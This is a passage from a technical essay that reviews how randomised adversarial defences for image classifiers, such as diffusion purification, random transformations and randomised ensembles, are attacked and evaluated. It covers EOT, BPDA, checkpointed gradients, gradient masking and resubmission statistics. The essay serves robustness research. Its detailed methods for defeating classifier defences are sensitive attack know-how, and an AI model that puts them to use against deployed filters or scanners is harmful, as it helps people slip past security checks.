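| CIFAR-10 | GDMP | 93.26% | 83.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | LM | 87.77% | 74.61% |
| CIFAR-100 | DiffPure | 53.18% | 26.52% |
| CIFAR-100 | GDMP | 64.20% | 40.23% |
| CIFAR-100 | LM | 68.09% | 46.29% |
| ImageNette | DiffPure | 97.03% | 95.31% |
| ImageNette | GDMP | 97.11% | 94.53% |
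| ImageNette | LM | 96.41% | 94.53% |

Resubmitting the same input lowers accuracy by about two points on ImageNette, a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it lowers accuracy by more than 20 points without any attack. DiffPure's worst-of-10 accuracy on CIFAR-100 falls to 4.69% under attack. The roughly 95% failure rate can't be attributed to the perturbations alone, because 73% of the unaltered pictures also fail at least once in ten submissions.

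The control should use as many draws as the attack. The clean figures seem to come from one set of ten draws per picture, while the attacked figures are the lowest found over up to 150 steps of ten draws each. An unaltered picture with q = 1% would pass the ten-draw control nine times in ten, but would almost certainly fail at least once in 1,500 draws. A stricter control would run the whole attack with the step size set to zero, so that the picture is never perturbed.

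Papers also need to make clear whether the clean accuracy they report is for a single draw or for the worst of several. Kassis and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 89.06% for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 next to their worst-of-10 results, far above the 76.56% in the table, although both teams used the same type of classifier. Different images and settings may explain part of the gap, but 89.06% looks more like a single-draw accuracy. If so, part of the apparent damage from the attack comes from the additional draws.

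If an attacker's unaltered message gets through the filter one time in fifty, he can resubmit it until it passes and doesn't need a perturbation. The defender still needs to distinguish errors on unaltered inputs from errors caused by perturbations, to decide whether to make the classifier more reliable in general or more resistant to altered inputs.

### One decisive failure, or a risk at every attempt

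In the laboratory example, the attacker needs the system to accept him only once. An altered photograph has a chance q of being accepted as a particular member of staff. This is smaller than the chance of it being mislabelled at all, because a wrong label might identify him as someone without access. If q is 10% and the system draws fresh noise each time, he gets in within five attempts 41% of the time. If the system reused its noise and he submitted the same photograph each time, his chance would stay at 10%, averaged over possible seeds.

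Now take a smuggler who wants to get a prohibited object past an automated baggage scanner. When the scanner recognises the object, a guard may open the bag, and the smuggler does not get another attempt. Let d be the chance that a failed attempt gets him caught. Each attempt succeeds with probability q, ends in capture with probability (1 − q)d, and otherwise leaves him free to try again. If he continues until he either succeeds or gets caught, his chance of success is

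q / (q + (1 − q)d)

| Chance of capture after a failed attempt (d) | Success if q = 1% | Success if q = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 1% | 50% | 92% |
| 5% | 17% | 69% |
| 20% | 4.8% | 36% |
| 100% | 1% | 10% |

The top row is the Nag Factor with no limit on attempts. In the bottom row the attacker has only one attempt, so fresh randomness gives him no advantage over a fixed-draw scanner with a randomly chosen seed. When q is small, even a small risk of capture greatly lowers his chance of success. With q = 1%, a 5% chance of capture after each failure reduces it from certainty to about one in six.

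He is also unlikely to know q. Each failure makes it more likely that his bag is one the scanner always recognises, so when failures are dangerous he has good reason to give up early or repack it.

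## Building an attack against a defence that changes at every query

Reported robustness can also be too high because the attack was weak, and more scoring draws do not correct for that. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* attacks a defence that applies random transformations to ImageNette pictures. It first uses AutoAttack, a popular package of four attacks that needs no manual tuning, and counts a picture as broken if the defence mislabels it even once during the whole search. This gives the attacker a great many draws, but accuracy is still 77.34%. The paper's own attack reduces accuracy to 6.34%, even though its finished pictures are scored on fresh draws, which is harder for the attacker.

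### Averaging over draws

Expectation over transformation (EOT), the attack that broke the resizing-and-padding defence, looks for one perturbation δ that raises the loss on average over the defence's draws:

maximise E_r[L(f(x + δ; r), y)], with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The attacker usually cannot compute this average exactly, because there are too many possible draws. But the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients, so he can estimate it by sampling. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, describe this as the standard technique for models with random components. The attacker makes m independent draws and averages their gradients:

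g = (1/m) Σⱼ ∇ₓL(f(x; rⱼ), y)

PGD then uses g in place of the gradient from a single draw, and makes m new draws at the next step.

The estimate is correct on average for any m, but it is noisy. If the gradient from one draw has variance s² around the true mean, the average of m gradients has variance s²/m. The typical error falls as 1/√m, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

Under an L∞ limit, PGD uses only the sign of each pixel's gradient, so the noise hinders the attack when it flips a sign. If the noise is normally distributed and a pixel's mean gradient is a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, one draw gives the right sign 54% of the time. Averaging ten draws raises this to 62%, a hundred draws to 84% and a thousand draws to 99.9%.

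### One stable gradient or many noisy steps

An attacker with a budget of 1,000 gradient computations could take 1,000 steps with one draw each or 100 steps with ten draws each. In theory the choice may not matter much. For a well-behaved problem and a suitable step size, the error after T noisy steps shrinks in proportion to 1/T + s/√T, where s is the standard deviation of the gradient noise from a single draw. Averaging m draws per step changes the second term to s/√(mT), which depends only on the total number of gradients, mT. Errors in successive steps partly cancel, so taking many noisy steps has some of the same effect as averaging draws within each step.

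In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses*, Gao, Shumailov and colleagues found that an attack often needs only one random draw per step. They reran published EOT attacks with the original code, but used one draw per step and adjusted the number and size of the steps.

| Defence | Published attack (steps × draws) | Success | Single-draw attack (steps) | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
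| Random input transformations | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 1,000 × 30 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | 500 × 10 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| The Odds are Odd | 100 × 40 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

The defences also include k-Winners-Take-All, which makes no random choices. In a separate test on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, a defence rotated each picture by a random angle of up to 90 degrees either way. The attack succeeded on every picture, both with ten steps and five draws per step and with fifty steps and one draw per step.

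The resizing-and-padding result is striking because Xie and colleagues' attack on 21 fixed patterns had mostly failed on fresh draws. The single-draw attack uses a new pattern at each step, so the final image reflects gradients from up to 200 patterns. The two attacks also differ in other ways, but a changing sample is much harder to overfit than a fixed one.

EOT began to help when the defence was more random. Gao and colleagues ran targeted attacks, in which the attacker chooses the wrong label in advance, against randomised smoothing with a noise strength of 0.5. Using 1,000 gradients either way, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of pictures with 100 steps and ten draws per step, compared with 34.8% with 1,000 steps and one draw per step.

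Step size probably explains part of this gap. Suppose ε is 8/255 and each step moves a pixel by 2/255, so a pixel can go from its original value to the limit in four steps. If a single draw gives the right sign 54% of the time, the pixel wanders back and forth and is on average only about a quarter of the way to the limit in the right direction, however long the attack runs. This assumes its mean gradient stays the same. Averaging 100 draws per step gets it 94% of the way. Single draws with a step ten times smaller get it 86% of the way, though this takes several hundred steps. With the smaller step, a short run of wrong signs moves the pixel only slightly, so its position depends on many more past draws.

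This fits Gao and colleagues' finding that single-draw attacks work if they run longer with smaller steps. Their plots for smoothing cover steps of 2/255 and 4/255 with a limit of 8/255, so a smaller step might have narrowed the gap.

Restarting a noisy attack many times is a poor substitute for either remedy. In the same example, ten single-draw attacks with the large step would produce ten pictures whose pixels are on average about a quarter of the way to the limit. The attacker can keep the best one, but a 224 × 224 colour picture has about 150,000 pixel values, so the random errors largely average out within each picture and all ten are about equally weak. Any fall in measured accuracy would come mostly from scoring against ten draws of the defence.

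### Robustness that comes from the classifier's mistakes

Gao and colleagues also ask why random preprocessing should help. The defence can make a difference only if its transformations sometimes change the classifier's label, because otherwise attacking the classifier is no harder with them than without them. But designers don't want the label to change on ordinary pictures, so they train the network to ignore the transformations.

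They illustrate the conflict with a problem that has one input number and two classes, centred at −1 and +1 with a standard deviation of 1. The undefended classifier goes by the sign of the input. The defence adds random noise with a mean of 1 before classifying. The designer can then retrain the classifier to allow for the shift, and finally take a majority vote over many draws. Their robustness measure is the share of correctly classified inputs that stay correct under attack. For a perturbation limit of 0.5 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formulas give:

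| Classifier | Correct without attack | Correct under attack | Share of correct inputs that stay correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, vote over unlimited draws | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

As Gao and colleagues say, the noise improves the robustness measure in the last column, and retraining and voting remove that improvement. But the share of all inputs classified correctly under attack, shown in the middle column, never improved. The noise made the classifier fail on many inputs even without an attack, and the robustness measure excludes those inputs. Testers who attack only the inputs that a defence already labels correctly should therefore report its clean accuracy next to the result.

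The same conflict appeared in real networks. Gao and colleagues tested versions of BaRT with up to six transformations on ImageNette. Fine-tuning the network on transformed images raised its clean accuracy above 90%, but also raised the attack's success rate to nearly 100%.

### Getting the right gradient

Averaging removes noise from a gradient, but does not help if every gradient is wrong. Some of BaRT's transformations, such as JPEG compression, have no useful gradient. Raff and colleagues therefore attacked BaRT with backward-pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which runs the real transformation on the forward pass and uses the gradient of a differentiable approximation on the backward pass.

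*Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* tests a rebuilt version of BaRT against attacks that use several kinds of gradient, all with EOT. Accuracy was 88% without an attack and 52% under an attack that mostly used BPDA. An attack that computed gradients as if each transformation left the picture unchanged reduced accuracy to 36%. The best attack used exact gradients wherever they existed and BPDA elsewhere, and reduced it to 25%. BPDA did poorly partly because the networks it used to imitate the transformations could move information by fewer than 11 pixels, while a random crop can shift parts of the picture much further.

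They then built the strongest defence of this type they could. They chose from 33 kinds of transformation, replaced the ones without usable gradients, and tuned the settings automatically for robustness. The defence transforms several copies of a picture, averages the network's outputs and picks the label with the highest average, so one scoring draw is a batch of random transformations.

Ordinary EOT lowered this defence's ImageNette accuracy only from 89% to 71%. The improved attack makes three changes:

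- It averages the network's raw class scores over the draws first, and then maximises the highest wrong score minus the correct one. Ordinary EOT computes a loss for each copy separately and averages the losses, which is further from how the defence decides.
- It gives more weight to the part of the gradient that flows through the network's skip connections, which are shortcuts past groups of layers.
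- It uses several momentum terms, which carry part of each earlier step into the next one and so average over past draws as well as current ones.

Together these changes reduced accuracy to 6%. The momentum method without the first two changes reduced it to 23%, and the first two without momentum reduced it to 51%. The gradients in the stronger attacks had lower variance, as the theory predicts. The attack still needed more than a thousand steps before accuracy levelled off, so a tester who stopped at the usual 40 or 100 steps would have overestimated the defence's accuracy.

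The effect was much smaller on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 33.8% under ordinary EOT and 29.9% under the improved attack. A weak attack can therefore overstate the robustness of two defences of the same type by very different amounts.

The same paper suggests that an attacker who needs only one success in several trials would want a very different attack from EOT. For plain resubmission this seems overstated. The chance of at least one success rises with q, so the picture with the highest q is the best choice however many attempts the attacker has. But the number of attempts does affect where extra effort helps most. With ten attempts, raising q from 0 to 0.1 increases the chance of success from 0 to 65%, while raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 makes almost no difference. EOT maximises the average loss, which is only a proxy for q and doesn't account for this effect.

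### Checks for a failed attack

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends averaging over the defence's randomness and adds a check in which the tester fixes the random draw at one value and attacks the resulting deterministic classifier. If the attack fails even then, randomness did not cause the failure, and the attack probably has a fault that the tester should repair. Once the attack succeeds, the tester restores the randomness gradually and confirms that the success rate begins to fall.

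Passing the first half of this check proves little. Xie and colleagues' attack on one fixed pattern would have passed, yet it barely worked on fresh draws. The check detects broken gradients but doesn't show whether the attack has averaged over enough draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps to see whether the success rate rises. The tester can also double the number of draws per step.

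They also warn designers not to rely on a large number of possible draws for security. A perturbation that works on a moderate sample of them often works on the rest, so an exponentially large set of draws need not make the attack exponentially harder. Xie and colleagues overlooked this when they dismissed an attack on all their patterns as impossible.

Carlini and colleagues allow a defence to keep fresh randomness secret in a white-box evaluation, provided the attacker knows its distribution. They don't allow this for one fixed random vector added to every output, because an attacker could work it out by comparing the observed output with the expected one.

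For ordinary networks, they also recommend gradient-free attacks, which use only the model's outputs, as a check on the gradients. Such an attack should beat a gradient attack only if the gradients are misleading. But they note that existing gradient-free attacks do poorly on randomised models, so when one fails against a randomised defence, it gives little reassurance about the gradients.

EOT does not guarantee a strong attack either. Tramèr and colleagues circumvented thirteen published defences, almost all of which had already been tested against attacks adapted to them. They found that researchers often reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence without considering how the new defence differed. They also found that some attacks used a loss that was a poor guide to success, so even a perfect optimiser could have failed. They advise using a loss for which higher values always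 mean a stronger attack.

### When mixing classifiers helps

The dispute over randomised ensembles, which pick one of several classifiers for each query, is about this problem with the loss. *Randomization matters* proves that for any deterministic classifier, some mixture beats it, but the theorem relies on the attacker having to choose a perturbation before the system picks a classifier. If the attacker can fool either of two classifiers, but not both with the same perturbation, picking between them with equal probability limits the attack to a 50% chance of success.

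For two classifiers and an attacker who always finds the best perturbation, the condition for a gain is easy to work out. Let a₁ and a₂ be their separate robust accuracies, and let d be the share of pictures on which he can fool either classifier but no single perturbation fools both. If the system picks each classifier half the time,

average robust accuracy = (a₁ + a₂)/2 + d/2

An equal mixture beats the better classifier only if d is larger than the gap between a₁ and a₂. With separate accuracies of 50% and 40% and d = 20%, the mixture reaches 55%. With 50% and 10%, it would need d above 40%. If an equal mixture falls short, picking the better classifier more often does not help the mixture beat that classifier alone, because average accuracy changes linearly as the probability of picking it rises from 50% to 100%. Apart from ties, the best choice is always an equal mixture or one classifier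 alone.

An attacker who keeps resubmitting removes even a real gain in robustness. If he can fool only one classifier at a time on a picture, then q = 0.5 in an equal mixture, and at least one of ten submissions succeeds 99.9% of the time. The defence holds only on pictures where he can fool neither classifier.

The paper also reported large gains in practice from a method called boosted adversarial training. The designer trains one classifier against attacks in the usual way, then trains another on adversarial examples made for it. Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022), in *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles*, rebuilt these ensembles and attacked them with two methods. One was adaptive PGD, the standard attack, which averages the loss over the classifiers. With only two classifiers the average is exact, so there is no sampling noise. The other was their own attack, ARC. The robust accuracies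 under L∞ attacks were:

| Dataset | One adversarially trained classifier (PGD) | Ensemble, adaptive PGD | Ensemble, ARC |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN (house numbers) | 53.55% | 65.99% | 52.01% |
| CIFAR-10 | 45.66% | 61.10% | 40.71% |
| CIFAR-100 | 22.29% | 33.37% | 17.45% |
| ImageNet | 24.33% | 35.92% | 19.54% |

The ensemble looks much better than the single classifier under adaptive PGD and worse under ARC.

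Arithmetic casts doubt on the middle column. The single classifier in the table is also the ensemble's main member, used for about 90% of queries. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made for that classifier alone reduce its accuracy to 45.66%. Even if the other member labelled all the perturbed pictures correctly, the ensemble's accuracy would be only 0.9 × 45.66% + 10%, or about 51%. An attack that leaves accuracy at 61% is therefore weaker than one that ignores the other member.

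ARC's 40.71% is close to 0.9 × 45.66%, about what the ensemble would score if its other member failed every time. That member seems to add almost no protection, so giving it a tenth of the queries makes the system worse. Dbouk and Shanbhag likewise found that the best policy under ARC was always to use the main classifier.

Adaptive PGD fails because averaging the loss can favour a perturbation that fools no classifier. For example, two classifiers might have boundaries at a distance of 1 from the input, one to the right and one straight up, with a perturbation limit of 1.2. Moving 1.2 to the right fools one of them, so the ensemble fails half the time. But the two gradients are equally strong at the input, so their average points diagonally. Moving 1.2 along the diagonal covers only 0.85 in each direction and crosses neither boundary. If each classifier's score is the signed distance from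 its boundary, the average cross-entropy loss (the usual training loss) is 0.62 at the diagonal point and 0.56 at the point that fools one classifier. An attacker maximising the average loss would therefore reject the better perturbation even if he found it.

This also explains why restarts did not help. When adaptive PGD used ten random restarts and kept the perturbation with the highest average loss, measured accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose slightly, from 61.10% to 62.95%.

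ARC works through the classifiers one at a time, starting with the one the system uses most. For each, it finds the smallest perturbation that crosses the decision boundary, combines this with the perturbation so far and rescales the result to fit the limit. It judges the result by the ensemble's expected accuracy rather than its average loss, and keeps it only if that accuracy does not rise. For linear two-class classifiers that all label the input correctly, Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that ARC finds a perturbation that fools at least one of them whenever one exists, and that adaptive PGD may not. For neural networks, ARC relies on repeated linear approximations and has no such guarantee, so the robustness it measures is still an upper bound.

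The gap between adaptive PGD and ARC was larger for an ensemble designed for diversity. Each of its three classifiers was about 87% accurate on perturbations made for the others but defenceless against perturbations made for itself. Adaptive PGD reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 43.36%, and ARC reduced it to 14.88%. ARC therefore fooled on average about two and a half of the three classifiers with one perturbation, far more than one would expect from the 87% figure.

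The experimental gains that made the idea attractive came from testing against a weak attack. This does not refute the theorem, which does not specify how to train a good mixture. Dbouk and Shanbhag mention later work by Meunier and colleagues that strengthens the theoretical case by dropping assumptions about the attacker's strategy.

### How an ensemble kept 90.8% accuracy under AutoAttack

Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024), in *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, built models that defeat automatic testing without being robust. They placed a small denoising network in front of an image classifier and trained only that network, very gently and for at most one pass through the data. The network hardly changes the image, but it produces gradients that don't help an attacker, a problem known as gradient masking. They then combined three such models into a randomised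 ensemble.

The table gives accuracy on 500 CIFAR-10 images for classifiers that had some adversarial training before the researchers added the front end. They attacked randomised models with a combination of AutoAttack's gradient attacks, including EOT, and Square, its gradient-free attack. In the transfer attack, they made adversarial images for the classifier without the front end and submitted them to the complete system.

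| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack, gradient attacks only | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| AutoAttack, with Square added | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Transfer attack | 15.2% | 18.2% |

The front end masked the gradients, which stopped the gradient attacks even on a single model with no randomness. The Square attack got around the masking on the single model but failed on the ensemble, probably because it compares outputs from successive queries, and the ensemble's outputs change for reasons unrelated to the image. With both gradient masking and randomness in place, AutoAttack overstated robust accuracy by more than 70 percentage points.

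Boytsov and colleagues present this as a weakness of AutoAttack and do not recommend the ensemble as a defence. AutoAttack can work well on randomised ensembles with usable gradients. For an ensemble of three classifiers of different designs with no front ends, accuracy was 29% under AutoAttack, about the same as the classifiers' average when attacked separately, and 64% under PGD without EOT. The package warns users when it detects randomness and recommends a special mode, but Boytsov and colleagues found the warning easy to miss. That mode contains only gradient attacks, which masked gradients can defeat.

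### Testing the attack on a known weakness

In *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022) propose checking an attack's strength by running it on a modified defence that is certain to be vulnerable.

For each test picture, the tester samples some points well inside the perturbation limit and others exactly on it. The tester then replaces only the network's final layer, training the new one to separate the two groups and to give the original picture the same label as the inner points. If the new layer separates them perfectly, every sampled point on the limit is an adversarial example. The tester then runs the original attack, and also tries about as many random points as the attack makes queries, to check that the planted examples are not too easy to find.

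The evaluations of eleven of thirteen published defences failed this test. Other researchers had already broken nine of those eleven, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. A failure shows that the attack was too weak to support the claim of robustness, but the defence may still be strong. Passing doesn't prove robustness, because the planted examples may be easier to find than the real ones.

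The tester would need to adapt the construction for a randomised defence, because the same point can produce different features on each draw. A planted example might fool the modified classifier on the draw used to build it and fail on most others, so the tester should measure each planted point's q on fresh draws and keep only the points with a high q. An attack that cannot find these points is too weak to support a robustness claim, however many draws the tester uses to score it.

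## Diffusion purification: how its reported robustness fell

Nie and colleagues reported in 2022 that DiffPure, their diffusion-based purifier, kept 70.64% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack. Three years later, Kassis and colleagues reported 17.19%. In between, attacks became stronger and testers began to score more than one draw. But testers also changed the classifier, the number of images and the length of the attack, so the difference between the two figures does not show how much either improvement lowered the reported accuracy.

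### The results side by side

All results in the table are for CIFAR-10 with an L∞ limit of 8/255. WRN-28-10 is a smaller network of the same type as WRN-70-16. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* is by Lee and Kim. Liu and colleagues' results come from *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2025), as Kassis and colleagues list them.

| Tester | Network | Pictures | Gradient method | Scoring | Robust accuracy |
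|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 512 | Adjoint | One draw | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | WRN-28-10 | 512 | Surrogate | One draw, mean of five runs | 46.84% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Probably 512 | Checkpointing | One draw | 62.11% |
| Liu and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | Probably 512 | Checkpointing | Worst of 20 draws of the final picture | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 256 | Corrected checkpointing | One draw | 48.05% |
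| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-28-10 | 256 | Corrected checkpointing | Worst of 20 draws of the final picture | 30.86% |
| Wang and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 512 | Checkpointing with coarser steps | Worst of ten draws, at every attack step | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 256 | Corrected checkpointing | Worst of ten draws, at every attack step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | WRN-70-16 | 256 | Corrected checkpointing | Majority vote of ten draws | 39.45% |

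Only rows with the same network and the same scoring are roughly comparable, and even those differ in the attack. Lee and Kim normally ran PGD for 200 steps, while Kassis and colleagues used AutoAttack with ten steps for their one-draw result, 20 for the 20-draw result and 100 for the last two rows. (The sample size for Liu and colleagues is an inference from their percentages, which fit 512 pictures.)

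The purifier also varies between studies. Kassis and colleagues removed the noise in 100 small steps, while Wang and colleagues used 20 larger ones. *ADBM* (2024), which proposes a different purifier and re-tests DiffPure, found that taking fewer steps with a standard random sampler significantly reduced both clean and robust accuracy. Some of the drop in robustness that Wang and colleagues measured may therefore come from their coarser purifier.

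### Why designers expected purification to work

If the diffusion model were perfect, the chance that an incoming picture x comes out as the purified picture x̂ would be

P(x̂ | x) ∝ p(x̂) · exp(−α‖x̂ − x‖² / (2(1 − α)))

Here p is the probability density of natural pictures, and α is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks as the purifier adds more noise. The first factor is larger for natural pictures and the second is larger for pictures close to the input, so an unnatural pattern of pixel changes should rarely survive. The formula still allows a natural-looking picture of the wrong class.

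Kassis and colleagues object that a real purifier depends on a neural network, which an attacker can manipulate like any other. They show that the gradient through the purifier, averaged over its draws, points towards inputs whose purified versions the classifier is more likely to get wrong. The attacker therefore changes what the purifier produces, as well as trying to get past it. This explains what the attack optimises but does not prove that a small perturbation will be enough, which has to be tested by experiment with correct gradients.

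### Four ways to get a gradient

DiffPure calls its denoising network up to 100 times for one CIFAR-10 picture. Ordinary backpropagation would have to keep the working of every layer in every call, which takes far too much memory. Attackers have tried four ways around this:

- BPDA usually computes the gradient as if the purifier had left the picture unchanged.
- The adjoint method solves a second differential equation to recover the gradient. It needs little memory and is exact in theory, but numerical errors accumulate in practice.
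- The surrogate method attacks a version of the purifier with fewer, larger denoising steps, so that ordinary backpropagation fits in memory.
- Checkpointing stores only the partly cleaned picture after each step. On the way back, it recomputes one step at a time, takes that step's gradient and discards the working. This costs about one extra forward run and is exact if each recomputed step matches the original.

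In Lee and Kim's experiments, DiffPure's accuracy under PGD with EOT was 74.38% with adjoint gradients but 46.84% with surrogate gradients. Under BPDA, it was 81.45%. Nie and colleagues had used the adjoint method, so most of the robustness they reported beyond about 47% probably came from poor gradients.

Reported robustness also depended on the attack algorithm. AutoAttack with surrogate gradients reduced accuracy only to 63.60%, so Lee and Kim recommended PGD with EOT for diffusion purifiers.

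Other teams reached similar figures with different attacks. *DiffAttack* (2023) introduced a method that works through the purifier in segments, with an added loss at intermediate steps to disrupt the denoising. Kassis and colleagues list its result as 46.88%. *ADBM* measured 45.83% using PGD with many steps, many draws per step and exact gradients from checkpointing. The settings differ, but single-draw accuracy for DiffPure had already fallen to the mid-40s before anyone corrected the faults that Kassis and colleagues later found.

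### What goes wrong in checkpointing

Checkpointing gives the right gradient only if the backward pass recreates the forward pass exactly. Kassis and colleagues examined earlier attack code and found several ways the recreated pass could differ from the original.

One source of gradient error is a mismatch in the time steps. The denoising network takes the current time in the process as an input, and torchsde, a popular solver library, stores this time in its own number format. If the code for the backward pass uses ordinary numbers, small rounding differences build up and the network receives slightly different times than it did in the forward pass. On one CIFAR-10 image, the resulting error was over 90% of the length of the correct gradient once the noising time reached about a third of DiffPure's normal setting, and 100% at the normal setting.

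An error of 100% is not enough to conclude, as Kassis and colleagues do, that the faulty gradient was nearly perpendicular to the correct one. Two perpendicular gradients of equal length would differ by 141%, and the error could also be 100% if the faulty gradient had shrunk to almost nothing. Kassis and colleagues say only that earlier teams "likely" used this library, so it is unclear how much the fault contributed to any published result.

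The backward pass should also reuse the random noise from the forward pass. This hardly matters for plain DiffPure, because each step adds its noise to the image, and adding a constant does not change the gradient. It can matter for purifiers that also use random numbers to decide how to guide the denoising.

Guidance causes another problem. At each step, GDMP compares the partly cleaned picture with the incoming one and pulls it closer, so the incoming picture affects the result both as the starting point and as the guide. Earlier attacks followed only the path from the starting point. Because the pull is itself a gradient, following the guidance path requires second derivatives, which standard software does not keep by default.

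On a test picture, leaving out the guidance terms produced an error more than 10,000 times the size of the correct gradient. Kassis and colleagues call such gradients "essentially meaningless" for optimisation. But Lee and Kim's surrogate attack, which also left out these terms, reduced GDMP's accuracy to 24.06%, compared with 75.59% under BPDA. Kassis and colleagues included the terms and reduced accuracy to 19.53%. PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, so a gradient that is far too long or too short can still be useful if enough of its signs are right.

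They found a different fault in Wang and colleagues' code. It ran the purifier forwards in small steps, then computed gradients for steps twice as large, using the images saved from the small steps. The resulting error was about as large as the correct gradient.

These checks compare gradients on single images. They show that the faults exist, but do not measure how much each one reduced attack success.

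### Better gradients or more draws?

Kassis and colleagues measured DiffPure's robustness at 48.05% in their one-draw test, compared with 62.11% in Liu and colleagues' test. They attribute the 14-point fall to gradient errors, since both teams used checkpointing. But they also averaged each gradient over 128 draws, while earlier teams typically used 10 to 20, so less noisy gradients may explain some of the fall.

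Their comparison with the surrogate method is less favourable than it looks. They list Lee and Kim's result as 48.28%, slightly above their own, but Lee and Kim reported a mean of 46.84% with a standard deviation of 1.44, which add up to exactly 48.28%. The 24.53% listed for GDMP is also a sum, of a 24.06% mean and a standard deviation of 0.47. When the means are used instead, the corrected gradients did about a point worse than Lee and Kim's 2023 attack on DiffPure, a difference of only three pictures in 256, and four or five points better on GDMP. The corrected attack used ten steps, however, so it may be more efficient.

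A direct test by Kassis and colleagues also suggests that exact gradients strengthen an attack only slightly more than a good approximation does. With the same attack on the larger network, majority-vote accuracy was 43.75% under surrogate gradients and 39.45% under exact ones. The difference is 11 images out of 256, which is too few to prove the advantage "unequivocally", the word they use.

The effect of the scoring rule is easiest to see on the smaller network, where both teams report one-draw and 20-draw results:

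| Attack on DiffPure, WRN-28-10 | One draw | Worst of 20 draws |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 62.11% | 56.25% |
| Kassis and colleagues | 48.05% | 30.86% |

Nineteen extra draws lowered accuracy by 6 points under the weaker attack and by 17 under the stronger one, so the two errors do not simply add up. A weak attack leaves many pictures with a failure probability of practically zero, and resubmitting those gains nothing. A better attack raises many of these probabilities to 10% or 20%. The defence will then usually survive a single draw on such a picture, but will usually fail at least once in 20.

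This comparison is still confounded, because Kassis and colleagues doubled the number of attack steps and cut the draws per gradient from 128 to ten between their two tests. The 20-draw column is the better test of the gradients, because there they copied Liu and colleagues' set-up. Their result was still 25 points lower. For GDMP, the same change lowered worst-of-20 accuracy from 40.97% to 10.55%.

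### Ten draws, or a thousand?

The best-known figure, 17.19%, comes from testing the larger network with a "10-evaluation protocol". This protocol scores ten new copies at every attack step, so it allows up to 1,000 draws in all, not just ten.

Two tests on the same network suggest how much this matters. When Kassis and colleagues ran 20 attack steps and scored only the final picture, DiffPure survived all 20 draws on 35.16% of pictures. When they made the attack five times as long and scored the picture at every step, accuracy fell to 17.19%, even though the second test has the smaller number in its name. The extra scoring draws account for only part of the fall, because the attack was also longer.

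They also varied the number of copies per step. In the table, "any failure" means that one wrong label ends the attack.

| Copies per step | DiffPure, any failure | DiffPure, majority vote | GDMP, any failure | GDMP, majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.16% | 35.16% | 8.59% | 8.59% |
| 10 | 17.19% | 39.45% | 7.03% | 16.80% |
| 128 | 17.58% | 47.72% | 5.47% | 32.81% |

Kassis and colleagues take the first column as proof that single evaluation gives an illusion of robustness, but its first row may be mislabelled. The figures there for one copy, 35.16% and 8.59%, are identical to those they report for the same network and purifiers in the 20-draw test. Two exact matches are unlikely to be a coincidence, so the row may show the 20-draw result. Even if the label is correct, the test checks one copy at each of 100 steps, so it is not single-draw scoring.

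In the last two rows, going from ten copies to 128 gives the attacker up to 12,800 draws, yet DiffPure's accuracy rose by one picture. Apparently, nearly every picture that this attack could defeat had already failed with ten copies. The remaining sixth or so must fail extremely rarely, since a picture that passes 12,800 draws very probably has an average failure probability below 0.03% over the attack. DiffPure therefore protects some pictures against this attack at this perturbation limit, even when the attacker gets thousands of draws.

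Stopping at the first success affects the majority-vote results too. If a picture gets the correct label on 80% of draws, a majority vote over ten copies is wrong (six or more wrong labels) only 0.6% of the time. If the test takes a new vote at each of 100 steps, at least one vote is wrong 47% of the time. The 39.45% figure is therefore probably lower than the accuracy a voting system would achieve if the attacker submitted each final picture once.

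Wang and colleagues' average scores may have a similar bias, because their test keeps the lowest robustness found at any step. Their pseudocode appears to take this minimum separately for each picture. If so, a picture that always had an 80% chance of a correct label would score about 49% on average after one run of 50 steps, only because the test keeps the lowest-scoring set of ten draws.

Neither protocol includes a matching control on unaltered images. Kassis and colleagues confirm in an appendix that the clean accuracy they report alongside their worst-of-10 results, 89.06% for DiffPure, comes from one purified copy of each image.

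Computing time explains much of this design. On one A100 graphics processor, a gradient averaged over ten copies takes about 17 seconds. A 100-step attack on one picture then takes 28 minutes, and 256 pictures would take about five days if none of the attacks stopped early. Stopping at the first success and using only 256 pictures both save a great deal of computing. The small sample does less harm than the counting rule. The 95% confidence interval for the 17.19% figure, from sampling pictures, runs from roughly 13% to 22%.

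DiffPure's accuracy also fell on ImageNet. With a limit of 4/255 and eight copies per step, it dropped from about 74% to 12.11% with one classifier and 21.09% with another.

### Does averaging hold the attack back?

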